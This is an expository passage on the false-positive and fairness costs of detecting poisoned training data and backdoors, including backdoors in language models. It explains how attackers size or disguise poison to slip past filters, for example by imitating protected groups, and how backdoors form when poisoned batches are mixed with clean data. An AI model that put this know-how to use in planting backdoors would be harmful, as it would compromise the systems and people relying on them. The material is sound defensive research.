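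A refusal rate also includes correct refusals, so it isn't quite a false-positive rate. Even at a rate of 0.05%, a service that handled 100 million requests a day would refuse 50,000 of them.

An average false alarm rate can also hide a much higher rate for one kind of user. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes independent tests of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model whose safeguards could divert a request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 93.18% to 55.56% with the safeguards on. On more general agent tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 handled itself, 17.6% for diverted tasks and 22.0% overall, which implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. People who ask advanced science questions may therefore have had far more false alarms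 than the average user.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary from June 2026, argues that losing access to the stronger model on about 5% of requests was better than never having it, since Anthropic would not have released it without safeguards. This argument is reasonable for people whose requests rarely trigger the filter, but weaker for those whose work triggers it constantly, because they get little benefit from the stronger model.

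In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. It also said the filters would still block some harmless requests because it had chosen a wide safety margin to account for the model's greater hacking ability.

### When the flagged data are worthless

Some false alarms do no harm. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, studied CLIP, a method that trains a model on images and captions from the web so that each image is represented similarly to its caption. Poisoning 0.01% of the pairs was enough for an attack to succeed every time.

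Huang and colleagues looked for local outliers, examples in a sparser neighbourhood than the examples around them. Let d(q) be the distance from example q to its k-th nearest neighbour. One of their scores is the average, over the k nearest neighbours o, of

d(q) / d(o).

A score well above 1 means q is more isolated than its neighbours. The researchers calculated scores within random batches of 1,024 examples. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a poisoned image is usually the only one in its batch, so its neighbours are clean images with quite different representations. With a ResNet-50 image network, the AUROC was at least 0.97 against all ten attacks. With a different network, it fell to about 0.71 for a clean-label attack.

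They then deleted the 10% of pairs with the highest scores on a related measure and retrained the model. Attack success fell below 1% for most attacks. If 0.01% of the data was poisoned, at least 999 of every 1,000 deleted pairs were clean, yet deleting them did not significantly change accuracy on clean images.

Many of the most suspicious clean images were placeholders that read "this image is no longer available", each paired with the missing photograph's caption. Another 798 were nearly identical pictures of birthday cakes, all with the same caption. The researchers recovered a pattern that made a publicly released model label 98.9% of test images as this cake. Apparently nobody had planted this backdoor, but deleting the cakes would still have improved the dataset.

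These results are good evidence that low precision need not do much harm when the data come from the open web. They don't show what happens to rare groups, because the main results give overall accuracy without separate figures for them. The model classified only about 17% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly, so if ten of the 1,000 classes had lost half their accuracy, the average would have fallen by less than 0.1 points. The researchers also inspected only the highest-ranked of the roughly 230,000 images the filter deleted, and these may be much junkier than the rest.

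A legitimate group that makes up 0.01% of the data would also usually have only one member in a batch. Whether that member gets a high score depends on how close it lies to images from other groups. The filter might keep a Japanese stop sign because it lies fairly close to other road signs, but delete a photograph of a ceremony that appears nowhere else in the data. To measure how rare groups are affected, someone would need to label a few of them, count how many of their images the filter deletes and test the retrained model on each group.

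### Error rates from one setting may not hold in another

In the invented dataset, the overall false-positive rate is 1% partly because the minority group is small. If that group made up 10% of the clean data, the detector would wrongly flag 2.7% of clean examples, even if the rate within each group stayed the same. A published false-positive rate therefore depends on the mix of people or images in the test data.

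It can also depend on how somebody trained the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a detector that checks a fine-tuned language model without running it. The detector subtracts another model's weights from the suspect's. If ΔW is the difference in one table of weights and x is the usual internal representation of a word or word fragment, the length of ΔW·x measures how differently the two models respond to it. The detector averages this length over several tables to get σ, then calculates

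z = (σ − μ) / s,

where μ and s are the usual mean and standard deviation for that fragment in comparisons between clean fine-tuned models. A very large z suggests that the fragment belongs to a trigger.

Khilar set the detector's threshold at the highest score among clean models held back from the other calculations. The detector then flagged every backdoored model and no clean one, but all of those clean models had the same training recipe. Khilar also trained six clean models at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. That change caused the detector to flag two of them, with scores of 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold.

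Rescaling each model's weight changes to a standard size removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in that test. The fix is promising, but a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 39% would still produce no false alarms in 6 models about 5% of the time. For one of the three model families, the threshold was based on a single clean model.

A clean model from an unusual training run resembles a rare but valid example, and it got a high score because the reference models included nothing like it. False alarms can change even when the training recipe stays the same, as they did when Tamang changed only the random seed. A developer should therefore measure the false-positive rate on models and data like their own before using a published threshold.

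### Choosing a response and a threshold

A flag doesn't have to lead to deletion. To compare the alternatives, let r be the probability that an example with a given outlier score is poisoned, and L the harm from leaving one poisoned example alone. A response costs c if the example turns out to be clean, plus k whether or not it is clean. If the example is poisoned, a share ρ of the harm remains. The expected costs are:

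- do nothing: rL
- respond: k + (1 − r)c + rρL.

Responding is cheaper when

r > (c + k) / (c + (1 − ρ)L).

The best threshold is the outlier score at which r reaches this minimum. A cheaper or more reversible response lowers the minimum, so the detector should flag more examples. For deletion, k and ρ are both 0, so the minimum is c/(c + L).

Suppose that deleting an ordinary clean example costs 1, deleting a clean minority example costs 20 because it has few substitutes, and leaving a poisoned example in the data costs 200. These are illustrative values for four responses:

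| Response | c, ordinary | c, minority | k | ρ | Minimum r, ordinary | Minimum r, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 1 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.50% | 9.1% |
| Halve the example's weight | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50% | 9.1% |
| Ask a person to review it | 0.05 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.14% | 0.66% |
| Quarantine | 0.1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10% | 1.0% |

In the million-example illustration, a flagged example has a 2.3% chance of being poisoned. If that chance is the same for ordinary and minority examples, deletion is worthwhile only for the ordinary ones, while review and quarantine are worthwhile for both. A developer who can't tell the two groups apart has to use the average cost of a false alarm, which is 4.8. Deletion is then worthwhile only if r is at least 2.4%, so deleting everything flagged is slightly worse than doing nothing.

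The harm from poison isn't proportional to the number of poisoned examples. In Souly and colleagues' main experiments, 250 documents produced a backdoor and 100 did not, so a filter that caught 60% of the 250 might have been enough. But an attacker who knew this could upload 625 documents and still have 250 left. Against a filter that catches 95%, the attacker would need 5,000. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* concludes that filters need to catch nearly all the poison, which makes sense if extra documents are easy to upload. If they are hard to upload, a higher threshold for flagging documents, with fewer false alarms, may be good enough.

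**Human review** works best when a person can see what is wrong. A reviewer will notice that a stickered stop sign is labelled "speed limit", but may approve clean-label poison because its label is correct. A reviewer who doesn't know Japanese signs may reject a correctly labelled red triangle. Rejections like this raise c for the minority group, which raises the minimum r. The two-stage jailbreak filter replaces the person with a stronger classifier, which lowers k enough for the probe to flag one exchange in 18.

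**Down-weighting** keeps a suspicious example but reduces its influence on training. If halving the weight halves both the harm from a poisoned example and the value of a clean one, the best threshold is the same as for deletion, as the table shows. Down-weighting is therefore useful only when it changes harm and value by different proportions. For example, a small reduction might prevent a backdoor from forming while leaving a rare group enough weight for the model to learn it.

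Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, analyse a related method that limits every example's influence to at most τ. A low limit discards some of what rare, influential examples teach, and a high limit gives poison more power. In their theory, the error from lost information is proportional to τ^(−β), and the error from poison to ετ^γ, where ε is the share of poisoned data and β and γ are positive constants. The two balance when τ is proportional to

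ε^(−1/(β + γ)).

If β and γ are both 1, a hundred times as much poison lowers the best limit by a factor of ten. A developer who overestimates the amount of poison will therefore suppress rare examples more than necessary. The theory concerns overall performance in a simplified model, so it gives no figures for a particular backdoor or minority group.

**Quarantine** holds suspicious examples out of training until the developer knows more. It does less harm than deletion because the developer can restore the Japanese signs later. Security staff face a similar choice when an alarm suggests that a user is a hacker. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) proposes policies based on waiting times, because acting on every signal is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

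At run time, a system can respond more mildly to a flagged request by providing a weaker service instead of refusing. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that some flagged requests go to a less capable model, while others are blocked. To reduce false alarms, the company also uses signals about whether an account is trustworthy, which probably helps established users more than new ones.

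Testing a quarantined batch by itself can be misleading. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts containing the name "Michael". A second copy of the model, trained only on those lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, and the resulting model answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

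Their explanation is that every example in the poisoned batch contains the name, so the model can't tell whether the German influence goes with the name or with writing lists. Adding ordinary lists without the name teaches the model to link the influence to the name, as the attacker intended. So if a developer releases a batch from quarantine because a model trained on it alone behaves well, mixing that batch with clean data could create a backdoor.

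**Collecting more examples of the flagged kind** is expensive, but it could help the detector as well as the model. If the company obtained 500 more Japanese stop signs from a source it trusts, the original 100 would be less isolated, so their r would fall and fewer of them would exceed the threshold. The company could also check whether the original signs' labels agree with the new ones.

The new examples must contain the suspicious feature. Clarke and colleagues trained an image classifier on 500 handwritten digits that had a white patch and the false label "7". The classifier then labelled 9.8% of patched digits from other classes as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch raised that share to 60.5%. Collecting ordinary stop signs might likewise strengthen the sticker backdoor, because the model would learn that only signs with stickers mean "speed limit". Correctly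 labelled stop signs with the sticker should weaken the backdoor.

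## What it means for a detector to be fair

If a detector flags one group's examples more often than another's, it may be biased against that group, or more of that group's examples may be poisoned. To judge which, someone has to decide what should be equal between the groups, and several reasonable answers contradict one another.

### Four standards and one set of counts

Suppose the road-sign company now has a larger collection, and an attacker has poisoned photographs of both American and Japanese signs. The table counts each poisoned photograph in the group it appears to belong to (the numbers are invented).

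| | American signs | Japanese signs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Poisoned photographs | 100 | 100 |
| Clean photographs flagged | 200 | 20 |
| Poisoned photographs flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Flagging rate | 2.9% | 10.0% |
| False-positive rate | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Precision | 31% | 82% |
| Accuracy of the model trained after filtering | 97% | 88% |

If fairness means equal flagging rates, the filter is unfair to the Japanese signs, which it flags 3.5 times as often. If it means equal false-positive rates, the filter is fair. If it means equal precision, the filter is unfair to the American signs, because 69% of the flags on them are mistakes, compared with 18% for the Japanese signs. If it means equal accuracy after filtering, the filter is again unfair to the Japanese signs.

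The conflict comes from the poison rather than from a badly designed filter. Let π be the share of a group's examples that are poisoned, t the true-positive rate and u the false-positive rate. Then

flagging rate = πt + (1 − π)u,

and precision, by Axelsson's formula, is πt divided by this rate.

Suppose the filter catches the same share t of poisoned examples in both groups and wrongly flags the same share u of clean ones, but the fraction of examples that are poisoned, π, differs between the groups. The filter can then flag the same share of each group only if t = u, which means it flags clean and poisoned examples at the same rate. Precision, the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, can be equal only if the filter makes no false alarms or catches no poison.

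Accuracy after filtering is closest to what users experience, and the accuracy-parity ratio from federated learning measures it directly. But a model may be worse at Japanese signs because it had fewer of them to learn from. Comparing each group's accuracy with and without the filter would better show the filter's own effect.

Equal flagging is a poor standard when the poison is concentrated in one group. Even a filter that flagged photographs at random would meet it on average. The filter in the table flags 400 photographs, or 3.6% of the collection. If it had to flag 3.6% of each group, it could flag only 39 photographs of Japanese signs, so at least 61 of the 100 poisoned ones would remain. It would also have to flag 361 photographs of American signs, at least 261 of them clean. The company would then lose more clean photographs and keep more poisoned ones than it does now.

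Equal false-positive rates are a better standard for a poison filter, because the attacker's files aren't included in a group's rate. But measuring these rates requires knowing which group each example belongs to and which examples are clean, and a company that knew which examples were clean wouldn't need a filter. It could estimate the rates from a trusted sample instead, but the estimates would be imprecise for small groups. If the filter flags 1 of 50 trusted Japanese signs, the estimated rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 11%.

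Missing group labels are a common problem. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes a tool that clusters part of a dataset to look for groups an algorithm treats differently, then uses the rest to test whether the differences are statistically significant. *FairNet* (2025) uses an outlier score to find minority examples. On CelebA it found 74.2% of them while wrongly selecting 7.7% of other examples, and correcting the model's treatment of the selected examples raised worst-group accuracy from 77.9% to 81.9%. A poison filter might delete the same examples because of their high outlier scores.

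### Fair outlier detection

Most research on fair outlier detection concerns people whom an algorithm flags for inspection, such as suspected fraudsters. Being flagged is a burden even if the inspection finds nothing. In *Fair Outlier Detection*, Deepak P and Abraham (2020) argue that groups should share this burden in proportion to their size, even if true outliers are more common in some groups. They base this on luck egalitarianism, the view that people shouldn't be worse off because of things they didn't choose, such as their ethnicity.

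This argument is serious for stopping people at airports but much weaker for a poison filter, because a high flagging rate for one group may only mean that an attacker has uploaded many files resembling that group's. Equalising the rates would then shift the burden onto contributors who had nothing to do with the attack.

Deepak P and Abraham's method, FairLOF, modifies the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares how isolated an example is with how isolated its neighbours are. If LOF flags too few members of the largest group, FairLOF shortens the distance from an example to its k-th nearest neighbour by multiplying it by

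1 − λWD·Div.

Here Div is the share of the example's neighbours that belong to other groups, D is its own group's share of the data, W grows with the imbalance in the original flags, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. Several sensitive attributes can each contribute a term.

FairLOF was tested on four datasets about people. On census data, it reduced the gap between the groups' shares of the flagged records and their shares of the dataset by 40% compared with LOF. Of the records flagged by either method, 80% were still flagged by both. On a small set of student records, the gap shrank by only 17%. No dataset had labels for true outliers, so these results show how far FairLOF departs from LOF, but not which method finds outliers more accurately.

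The correction is also weakest for the smallest groups, because D is small for them. With a single attribute and the researchers' settings, W is at most 2, so for a group that makes up 1% of the data, the correction can shorten distances by at most 2%, which would hardly help the Japanese signs.

For a single attribute with few values, Deepak P and Abraham suggest the simpler method of ranking each group separately and flagging the same share of each. This doesn't work well for combinations of attributes. With 200 nationalities and ten ethnicities, there are 2,000 combinations, which may be more than the number of people the detector is supposed to flag.

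*FairOD* (Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu, 2020) also aims to flag every group at the same rate, but notes that a detector could do this by flagging people at random. Ideally, then, true outliers would also have the same chance of being flagged in every group. *FairOD* can't enforce this without labels for true outliers, so it preserves an ordinary detector's ranking within each group, assuming that ranking is accurate.

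The ordinary detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses each example and then reconstructs it. Unusual examples tend to have large reconstruction errors, which serve as outlier scores. FairOD trains the autoencoder to minimise

α × reconstruction error + (1 − α) × correlation between score and group + γ × change in ranking within groups,

where α and γ set the balance. The detector uses group labels in training but not when it scores a new example, since using them for individual decisions is unlawful in some settings.

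Across four real and two synthetic datasets, the ratio of the lower flagging rate to the higher one averaged close to 1, about nine times the ordinary autoencoder's ratio. Detection was about as accurate as before. The minority made up a fifth of the examples in every dataset, so the results are weak evidence about groups as rare as those poison filters tend to delete.

Shekhar and colleagues also consider requiring that each group's precision equal its base rate, so that the flagged examples wouldn't make outliers look more common than they are. They prove that a detector with equal flagging can't meet this requirement and also beat random selection. With equal flagging, overall precision is the average of the groups' precisions, weighted by group size. The overall base rate is the same weighted average of the groups' base rates. A detector that beats random selection has overall precision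 above the overall base rate, so its precision must exceed the base rate in at least one group. A poison filter can do without this requirement, because the examples it flags should contain a higher proportion of poison than the rest.

Zhang and Davidson (2020), in *Towards Fair Deep Anomaly Detection*, try to remove group information from a detector's representations. They start from deep SVDD, which trains a network to place normal examples near a fixed centre c and scores an example x by ‖f(x) − c‖², where f(x) is its representation. They add a second network that predicts each example's group from its representation, and they train the first network to keep normal examples near the centre while making those predictions inaccurate.

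They judge fairness by the 80% rule, a guideline from US employment regulation, which requires the lower flagging rate to be at least 80% of the higher one. On records of criminal defendants, deep SVDD flagged 198 people in one racial group and 336 in the other, while the fair version flagged 263 and 271. The fair version passed the rule on all four datasets, usually with a slight loss of accuracy. The road-sign filter has identical false-positive rates but would fail the rule badly, with a ratio of 29%.

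Zhang and Davidson also trained ordinary detectors on equal numbers of examples from each group. This usually helped only slightly, and on one set of handwritten digits it made the flagging rates less equal. Collecting more examples from a small group may therefore not be enough.

### Why detectors are biased in different directions

Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024), in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, investigated the causes with simulated data. They began with two groups of 1,000 examples with the same share of outliers, then changed one group at a time and compared an ordinary autoencoder, LOF, FairOD and isolation forest. Isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and gives high scores to examples that end up alone after few splits.

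In a test that removed up to 80% of one group and used outliers that formed a cluster, isolation forest and the autoencoder flagged more of the shrunken group's normal examples. LOF flagged the group less often, because it compares examples with their neighbours and the group's outliers stood out less once its normal examples were also spread thinly. FairOD treated the groups about equally. A company therefore can't assume that a small group will get too many flags, and a correction designed for one detector could make another less fair.

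Ding and colleagues then removed only outliers from one group, so that the groups had different base rates. All four detectors had lower precision in the group with fewer outliers, as expected from the formula for precision.

When one group consisted of many small clusters, LOF eventually flagged only members of that group. FairOD kept the groups' flagging rates closer together, but the divided group still had more false alarms. Broad labels could hide a similar problem. If the company compared "American" signs with "foreign" ones, a filter might treat the two groups equally overall and still delete most of the signs from one country.

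The simulations used simple distributions, and the researchers tuned the detectors for good results, so real error rates could be quite different. But *Fair Anomaly Detection For Imbalanced Groups* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports a related failure, in which existing fair detectors tend to flag most of the protected group's normal examples when that group is much smaller than the other. The paper proposes a detector that gives more attention to the smaller group's patterns during training.

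### Hiding poison in a protected group

Any rule that makes a group harder to flag also helps an attacker who can imitate that group. Suppose the company must flag the same share q of every group. If a group has G clean examples and the attacker adds m poisoned ones, at least

m − q(G + m)

of the poisoned examples survive. In the example above, if all 200 poisoned photographs had looked Japanese, at least 157 would have survived. Equal false-positive rates can create a similar opening. If genuine Japanese signs have high outlier scores, the company must raise their threshold to avoid too many false alarms, and poison that resembles them can then have higher scores without being flagged.

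In Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues' experiment, exempting images of blond men from deletion hardly weakened security, but the researchers knew which images were genuine. In practice, such a rule would have to rely on group labels that an attacker can fake.

The protected group may also be the victim of a subpopulation attack, the kind without a trigger in the Waterbirds and CelebA experiments. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, define such an attack by a function F that equals 1 for inputs in the chosen group and 0 for all others. If f is the model trained on clean data and f′ the model trained on poisoned data, the damage to the group is

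Pr[f′(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 1] − Pr[f(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 1].

The attacker wants this to be large, and wants the same difference for inputs with F(x) = 0 to stay near zero.

The attacker in this study doesn't know the model or its training data and can only add examples. The attacker uses a separate dataset from the same source to pick a group, either by recorded attributes such as age and race or by clustering representations. In the simplest version, the attacker adds examples from that group with a wrong label. On CIFAR-10, 126 poisoned images produced a 74% error rate in one group, while accuracy on other images stayed about the same. On a set of face photographs, 12 poisoned images produced a 40% error rate in one group.

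Jagielski and colleagues prove that models which decide from nearby examples are inherently vulnerable to such attacks. One such model gives each input the most common label among its nearest neighbours. If the company has 100 Japanese stop signs labelled "stop" and an attacker adds 126 similar ones labelled "warning", the model will usually label Japanese stop signs "warning". Exempting Japanese signs from filtering would keep all 126 in the training data, so an exemption meant to help the group could leave the model worse at recognising its signs.

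### Cleaning each subgroup separately

Training a model to be fair gives attackers another target. In *Towards Fair Classification Against Poisoning Attacks*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) attacked a classifier that predicts income from census records. It was trained to have equal true-positive rates, which means recognising the same share of high-earning women as of high-earning men. Their F-Attack looks for records that have a high loss under classifiers that meet this requirement, and adds them to the training data. The added records equalled 10% of the clean training set, and the attacker could mark them as female or male.

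The researchers tried two existing filters. One deletes records far from their nearest neighbours in the same class, and the other, SEVER, applies the spectral-signature calculation to gradients. Fairness in the table is 1 minus the difference between the two true-positive rates.

| Defence | Accuracy, fairness without attack | With poison marked female | With poison marked male |
|---|---|---|---|
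| None | 81.1%, 0.962 | 76.8%, 0.956 | 79.3%, 0.803 |
| Nearest-neighbour filter | 79.4%, 0.952 | 65.5%, 0.951 | 69.5%, 0.895 |
| SEVER | 81.2%, 0.969 | 77.3%, 0.942 | 77.2%, 0.943 |

Under attack, accuracy was about 10 points lower with the nearest-neighbour filter than with no defence. The filter may have deleted useful, isolated records and kept poison that lay close to other records, but the researchers don't report what it removed. SEVER made the model much fairer when the poison was marked male, but lowered accuracy by 2 points.

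Xu and colleagues observed that F-Attack's poison lies fairly close to the clean records in its class but farther from those that also share its gender. Their defence, Robust Fair Classification, therefore works within each combination of class and group:

1. Find the direction in which the subgroup's examples vary most, as spectral signatures do for a whole class.
2. Select the examples farthest out on one side of the average as possible poison, and those farthest out on the other side as another possible set.
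3. Retrain a fair classifier without each set in turn.
4. Delete the set whose removal most improves accuracy and fairness on clean validation data, then repeat.

In tests on the census data and records of criminal defendants, this method was more robust than the defences compared with it. It is also a good partial solution to the problem of hiding places. It compares Japanese signs with other Japanese signs, so being rare in the whole collection no longer makes them suspicious, and no group is exempt from cleaning.

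It still depends on group labels that the attacker can choose. It could also fail when poison outnumbers the genuine examples in a small group, because the direction of greatest variation doesn't show which side is genuine. The validation data should show this if they contain enough examples from the group. With only 20 Japanese signs in the validation set, each sign changes the measured accuracy on them by 5 points, so a method that tries many deletions could easily choose a deletion that helped by chance.

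Validation on clean data is also a poor test for backdoors, because deleting the stickered signs might not improve the results. The method is better suited to attacks like F-Attack, which damage accuracy or fairness on ordinary inputs.

### What several sources can guarantee

Konstantinov and Lampert proved in *Fairness-Aware Learning from Corrupted Data* (2022) that an attacker who alters a dataset can sometimes force any method that learns only from that dataset to produce an unfair classifier, however large the dataset is. The attacker can cause more unfairness when the protected group is smaller.

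Suppose photographs of Japanese stop signs, labeled "stop", make up 1% of a dataset, and an attacker adds an equal number of similar photographs labeled "warning". The dataset would look the same if "warning" were the true label and the attacker had added "stop", so nothing in it shows which half to delete. Collecting more data doesn't help if the attacker keeps pace. The attacker would need 50 times as many photographs to do this to a group that makes up half the data.

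Independent sources provide some of the missing information. Iofinova, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *FLEA*, assume that data come from N separate suppliers, more than half of them honest. For every pair of suppliers, FLEA adds up three quantities:

- the largest difference in error rate that any classifier of the chosen type could have between the two datasets
- the largest difference in unfairness that any such classifier could have between them
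- the difference in the share of examples that belong to the protected group.

With five suppliers, FLEA finds each one's third-smallest total distance, counting its zero distance from itself, and keeps the three suppliers with the lowest values. If three suppliers are honest and similar, each closely matches the other two. A harmful supplier can closely match only the other harmful one, so its third-smallest distance is large. Dishonest data that closely match the honest data may get through, but they can't do much damage to accuracy or fairness.

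If the honest suppliers draw from the same distribution, estimates of error and unfairness from the filtered data become more accurate as each supplier provides more examples. Unfairness here means the difference between two groups' rates of positive decisions, and the proof doesn't cover other definitions.

Iofinova and colleagues tested FLEA with gender as the protected attribute and eleven kinds of tampering, including none. The table gives the worst accuracy and fairness over all eleven, where 100% fairness means equal rates of positive decisions:

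| Data | Harmful sources | Fair training without FLEA | With FLEA | Honest sources only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census records, split at random | 2 of 5 | 66.2%, 77.6% | 70.2%, 97.9% | 70.3%, 98.2% |
| German credit records, split at random | 2 of 5 | 58.0%, 78.7% | 65.9%, 93.4% | 67.3%, 94.4% |
| US census, by state and district | 20 of 51 | 71.2%, 73.4% | 75.3%, 99.4% | 75.3%, 99.7% |
| US census, by state and district | 25 of 51 | 58.2%, 73.9% | 74.0%, 94.2% | 75.1%, 99.6% |

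These results are excellent even with almost half the sources corrupted, but gender divides the data into two large groups. If honest suppliers' data can differ from the overall population by a total variation distance of up to η, the theorem requires 18η to be less than the smaller group's share of the data. For a group that makes up 1%, η must be below about 0.06%, which real suppliers would rarely achieve.

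FLEA would also probably reject an honest supplier that provided only Japanese signs, because its data would differ from the others' in content and in group share. Even when nobody has attacked, FLEA keeps only about three of five suppliers, so it works best if each supplier has some of every group. The company also needs a record of who supplied what, because the guarantee is impossible once all the data have been merged.

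### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of high-risk systems to deal with both bias and poisoning. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, assessing people's credit and marking exams.

Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for biases likely to cause unlawful discrimination or to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and to take suitable measures against those biases. Training data must also be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Article 15 requires systems to resist attacks and, where appropriate, to include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

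A filter that a developer installs to comply with Article 15 could make the data less representative and so cause a problem under Article 10. The Act sets no maximum false-positive rate and doesn't specify which of the fairness standards compared above should apply. But it allows developers, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias when other data wouldn't be enough. A developer could plausibly rely on this to check whether a poison filter deletes too many of one group's records.

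These requirements were due to apply to the uses listed above from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone that date to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

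## Comparing suspects with trusted data

A filter that examines only the suspect dataset can't distinguish genuine odd groups from poisoned ones. A reference set of trusted clean examples gives the filter something to compare them with. But this comparison introduces a new source of error, because a genuine group that is missing from the reference set can look as foreign as the poison.

### Confusion training and ASSET

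Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, proposed confusion training. It deliberately spoils what a network knows about ordinary images, then checks which training examples the network still gets right:

1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset, so that it learns any backdoor along with everything else.
2. Take a random batch from the suspect dataset with its labels unchanged, and a batch from the reference set with a random wrong label on every image.
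3. Adjust the network to reduce [ℓ(suspect batch) + (λ − 1)ℓ(mislabelled batch)]/λ, where ℓ is the loss and λ is large enough for the mislabelled batch to dominate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new wrong labels each time, so that the network can't memorise them.
5. Drop the suspect examples with the highest loss and run another round on the rest, where any poison is now more concentrated.
6. Flag every example whose label the final network still predicts.

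In the road-sign example, training on the mislabelled reference photographs stops the network from associating red octagons with any particular label. None of these photographs has a sticker, so the network still associates the sticker with "speed limit", and the stickered signs are among the few photographs it still classifies as labelled. To limit false alarms, the full method flags examples only in classes that a separate statistical test identifies as likely targets.

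With 2,000 reference images, confusion training caught an average of at least 96% of the poison in each of 11 attacks on CIFAR-10. It flagged at most 3.5% of clean images under attack, and 2.2% when there was no poison. With only 250 reference images, it flagged between 2.0% and 21.4% of clean images under attack, and 12.5% when there was no poison. Accuracy after retraining stayed above 91%, so overall accuracy again reflected little of the loss.

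Qi and colleagues attribute the extra false alarms to a smaller reference set approximating the clean data less well, so the network keeps fitting many clean examples. The same should happen to a group missing from the reference set. If the set contains no red triangles, nothing weakens the link between red triangles and "stop". The network then keeps fitting the Japanese signs as it does the stickered ones, and the filter will probably flag them if it has marked their class as suspect.

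*ASSET* (2023) also starts from a clean reference set, but it tries to give the poison a high loss. It trains a network to lower the loss on the reference set and raise it on the suspect dataset. The two effects largely cancel for clean examples that resemble the reference set, but not for poison, so its loss stays high. An inner step looks for the most suspicious examples in each batch, because an ordinary batch may contain hardly any poison. Japanese signs with no counterpart in the reference set could also end up with a high loss.

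The two methods miss different attacks. *RPP*, which compares many detectors on CIFAR-10, reports that confusion training caught only 22% of the *Narcissus* poison, while *ASSET* caught 92% and flagged 4.3% of clean images. Confusion training depends on the network fitting the poison, and Gao and colleagues had found that *Narcissus* poison is harder to learn than clean data.

### Adding a few known poisons

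A reference set of clean examples shows only what is normal, so a filter that relies on it has to treat anything unusual as suspicious. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) also uses examples that an expert has confirmed as poisoned. Its standard set for CIFAR-10 has only 22 images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones.

A network trained on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, turns every image into a vector. For a suspect image i and a verified image j, let s_ij be the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Let g_j be 1 if the verified image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The suspect's score is

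Σⱼ exp(τs_ij)gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τs_ij),

where τ controls how much the most similar images count. SAGE removes the suspect if the score is at least 0.5.

This rule is less likely to remove unfamiliar examples than a comparison with clean data alone. An image equally similar to all 22 verified images scores 2/22, or 0.09, and stays in the dataset. With τ at 13, close to the values learned in one of the paper's tests, SAGE would remove an image only if it were about 0.18 more similar to the poisoned examples than to the clean ones. It would therefore probably keep a Japanese stop sign that resembled none of the verified images.

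Han and colleagues tested three attacks that each put 500 correctly labelled poisoned images into CIFAR-10 to make a network misclassify one chosen image. SAGE removed 769 to 995 images in total, including an average of at least 480 of the poisoned ones, and the attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. EPIc removed about 9,200 to 20,200 images in the same tests. SAGE was less effective against backdoors. It cut the success rate of *Narcissus* from 91% to 13%, but three attacks from *Wicked Oddities* still succeeded 27% to 46% of the time.

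The choice of clean examples mattered more than their number. SAGE wrongly removed about 180 to 220 clean images when the examples came equally from every class, but about 1,500 to 2,200 when Han and colleagues drew them at random without regard to class. If the set has too few clean images of some class, a poisoned image from that class may be the closest match for many clean ones. The same could happen within a class if the only red triangle in the verified set were poisoned, because every genuine Japanese stop sign would resemble it.

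Someone also has to find the first poisoned images. Han and colleagues cite an experiment by Zeng and colleagues in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images whose labels were correct. In the same work, five defences that rely on a clean reference set failed when less than 1% of that set was poisoned. SAGE's small set is easier to check thoroughly, but nobody has measured how SAGE performs if one of its supposedly clean images is poisoned.

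### A threshold set on clean data

The detector in *RPP* uses its clean examples only to choose a threshold. It assumes that noise is less likely to change a network's answer on an image with a trigger than on an ordinary image.

The defender first trains a network on the suspect data. The detector then makes J noisy copies of each image, usually three, and calculates

(1/J) Σⱼ maxₖ |pₖ(x) − pₖ(x + εⱼ)|,

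where pₖ is the probability of class k and εⱼ is random noise. This is the average of the largest change in any class probability. A low score is suspicious. The defender scores n clean calibration images in the same way and flags every suspect image that scores no higher than the ⌈α(n + 1)⌉-th lowest of them, where α is the intended false-positive rate.

With 100 calibration images and α at 5%, the threshold is the sixth-lowest score. A new clean image from the same distribution is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 positions among the calibration scores, so the chance that it falls at or below the sixth is 6/101, or 5.9%. In general, the false-positive rate is at most

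α + 1/(n + 1).

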